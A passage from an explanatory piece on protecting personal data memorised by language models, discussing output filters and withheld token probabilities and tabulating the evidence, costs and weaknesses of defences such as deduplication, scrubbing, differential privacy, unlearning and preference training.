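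A filter also has to recognise personal details, so it has the same problems as scrubbing software. The hospital's assistant may have a good reason to write Tessa Varndell's reference in a letter, and a filter that checks only the output can't determine whether the model copied it from the notes or recalled it. Checking answers against a list of training secrets would be more precise, but if the filter blocked 6841 and let other four-digit numbers through, the block would confirm the number.

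Developers can also withhold the probabilities of possible next tokens, which many of the strongest attacks use. This makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it, as Furukawa and Oprea's test on Gemini showed.

### Comparing the defences

The studies used different models and tests, so the figures below can't rank the defences against each other.

| Defence | What it protects | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
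|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Details repeated in copies of the same record | Leakage was proportional to repetition in GPT-2 | Cheap, but leaves facts that recur in different records |
| Scrubbing | Identifiers that the software finds | No names recovered from court cases, though the same software did the measuring | Placeholders spoiled 35.7% of medical and 15.2% of legal replies that needed personal details |
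| Answer-absent training | Answers missing from a page | Recalled answers fell from 63 to 2 in Donut, and to 0 in the other models | About twice as many examples, and refusals may reveal membership |
| Differential privacy | The contribution of each record | Names extracted from court cases fell from 23% to 3% | Perplexity rose from 9 to 14, and repeated facts can still leak |
| Regularization | Nothing, in the one test on discharge summaries | Names recovered rose from 91 to more than 6,800 | Task score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.68 |
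| Preference training | Identifiers that the model would otherwise write | Names recovered fell from 48 to 3 in an 8B model, with a smaller effect in a 1B model | Task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 in the 8B model, and details may remain in the weights |
| Unlearning | Chosen facts, against some ordinary questions | 72.8% to 84.3% of answers still counted as leaks under attack, against 87.5% before | Task score fell from 0.74 to 0.64 in an 8B model on hospital records |
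| Output filters | Details in answers that pass through the filter | The weights stay the same, so the details remain stored | Can block legitimate answers, and fails if someone has the weights |
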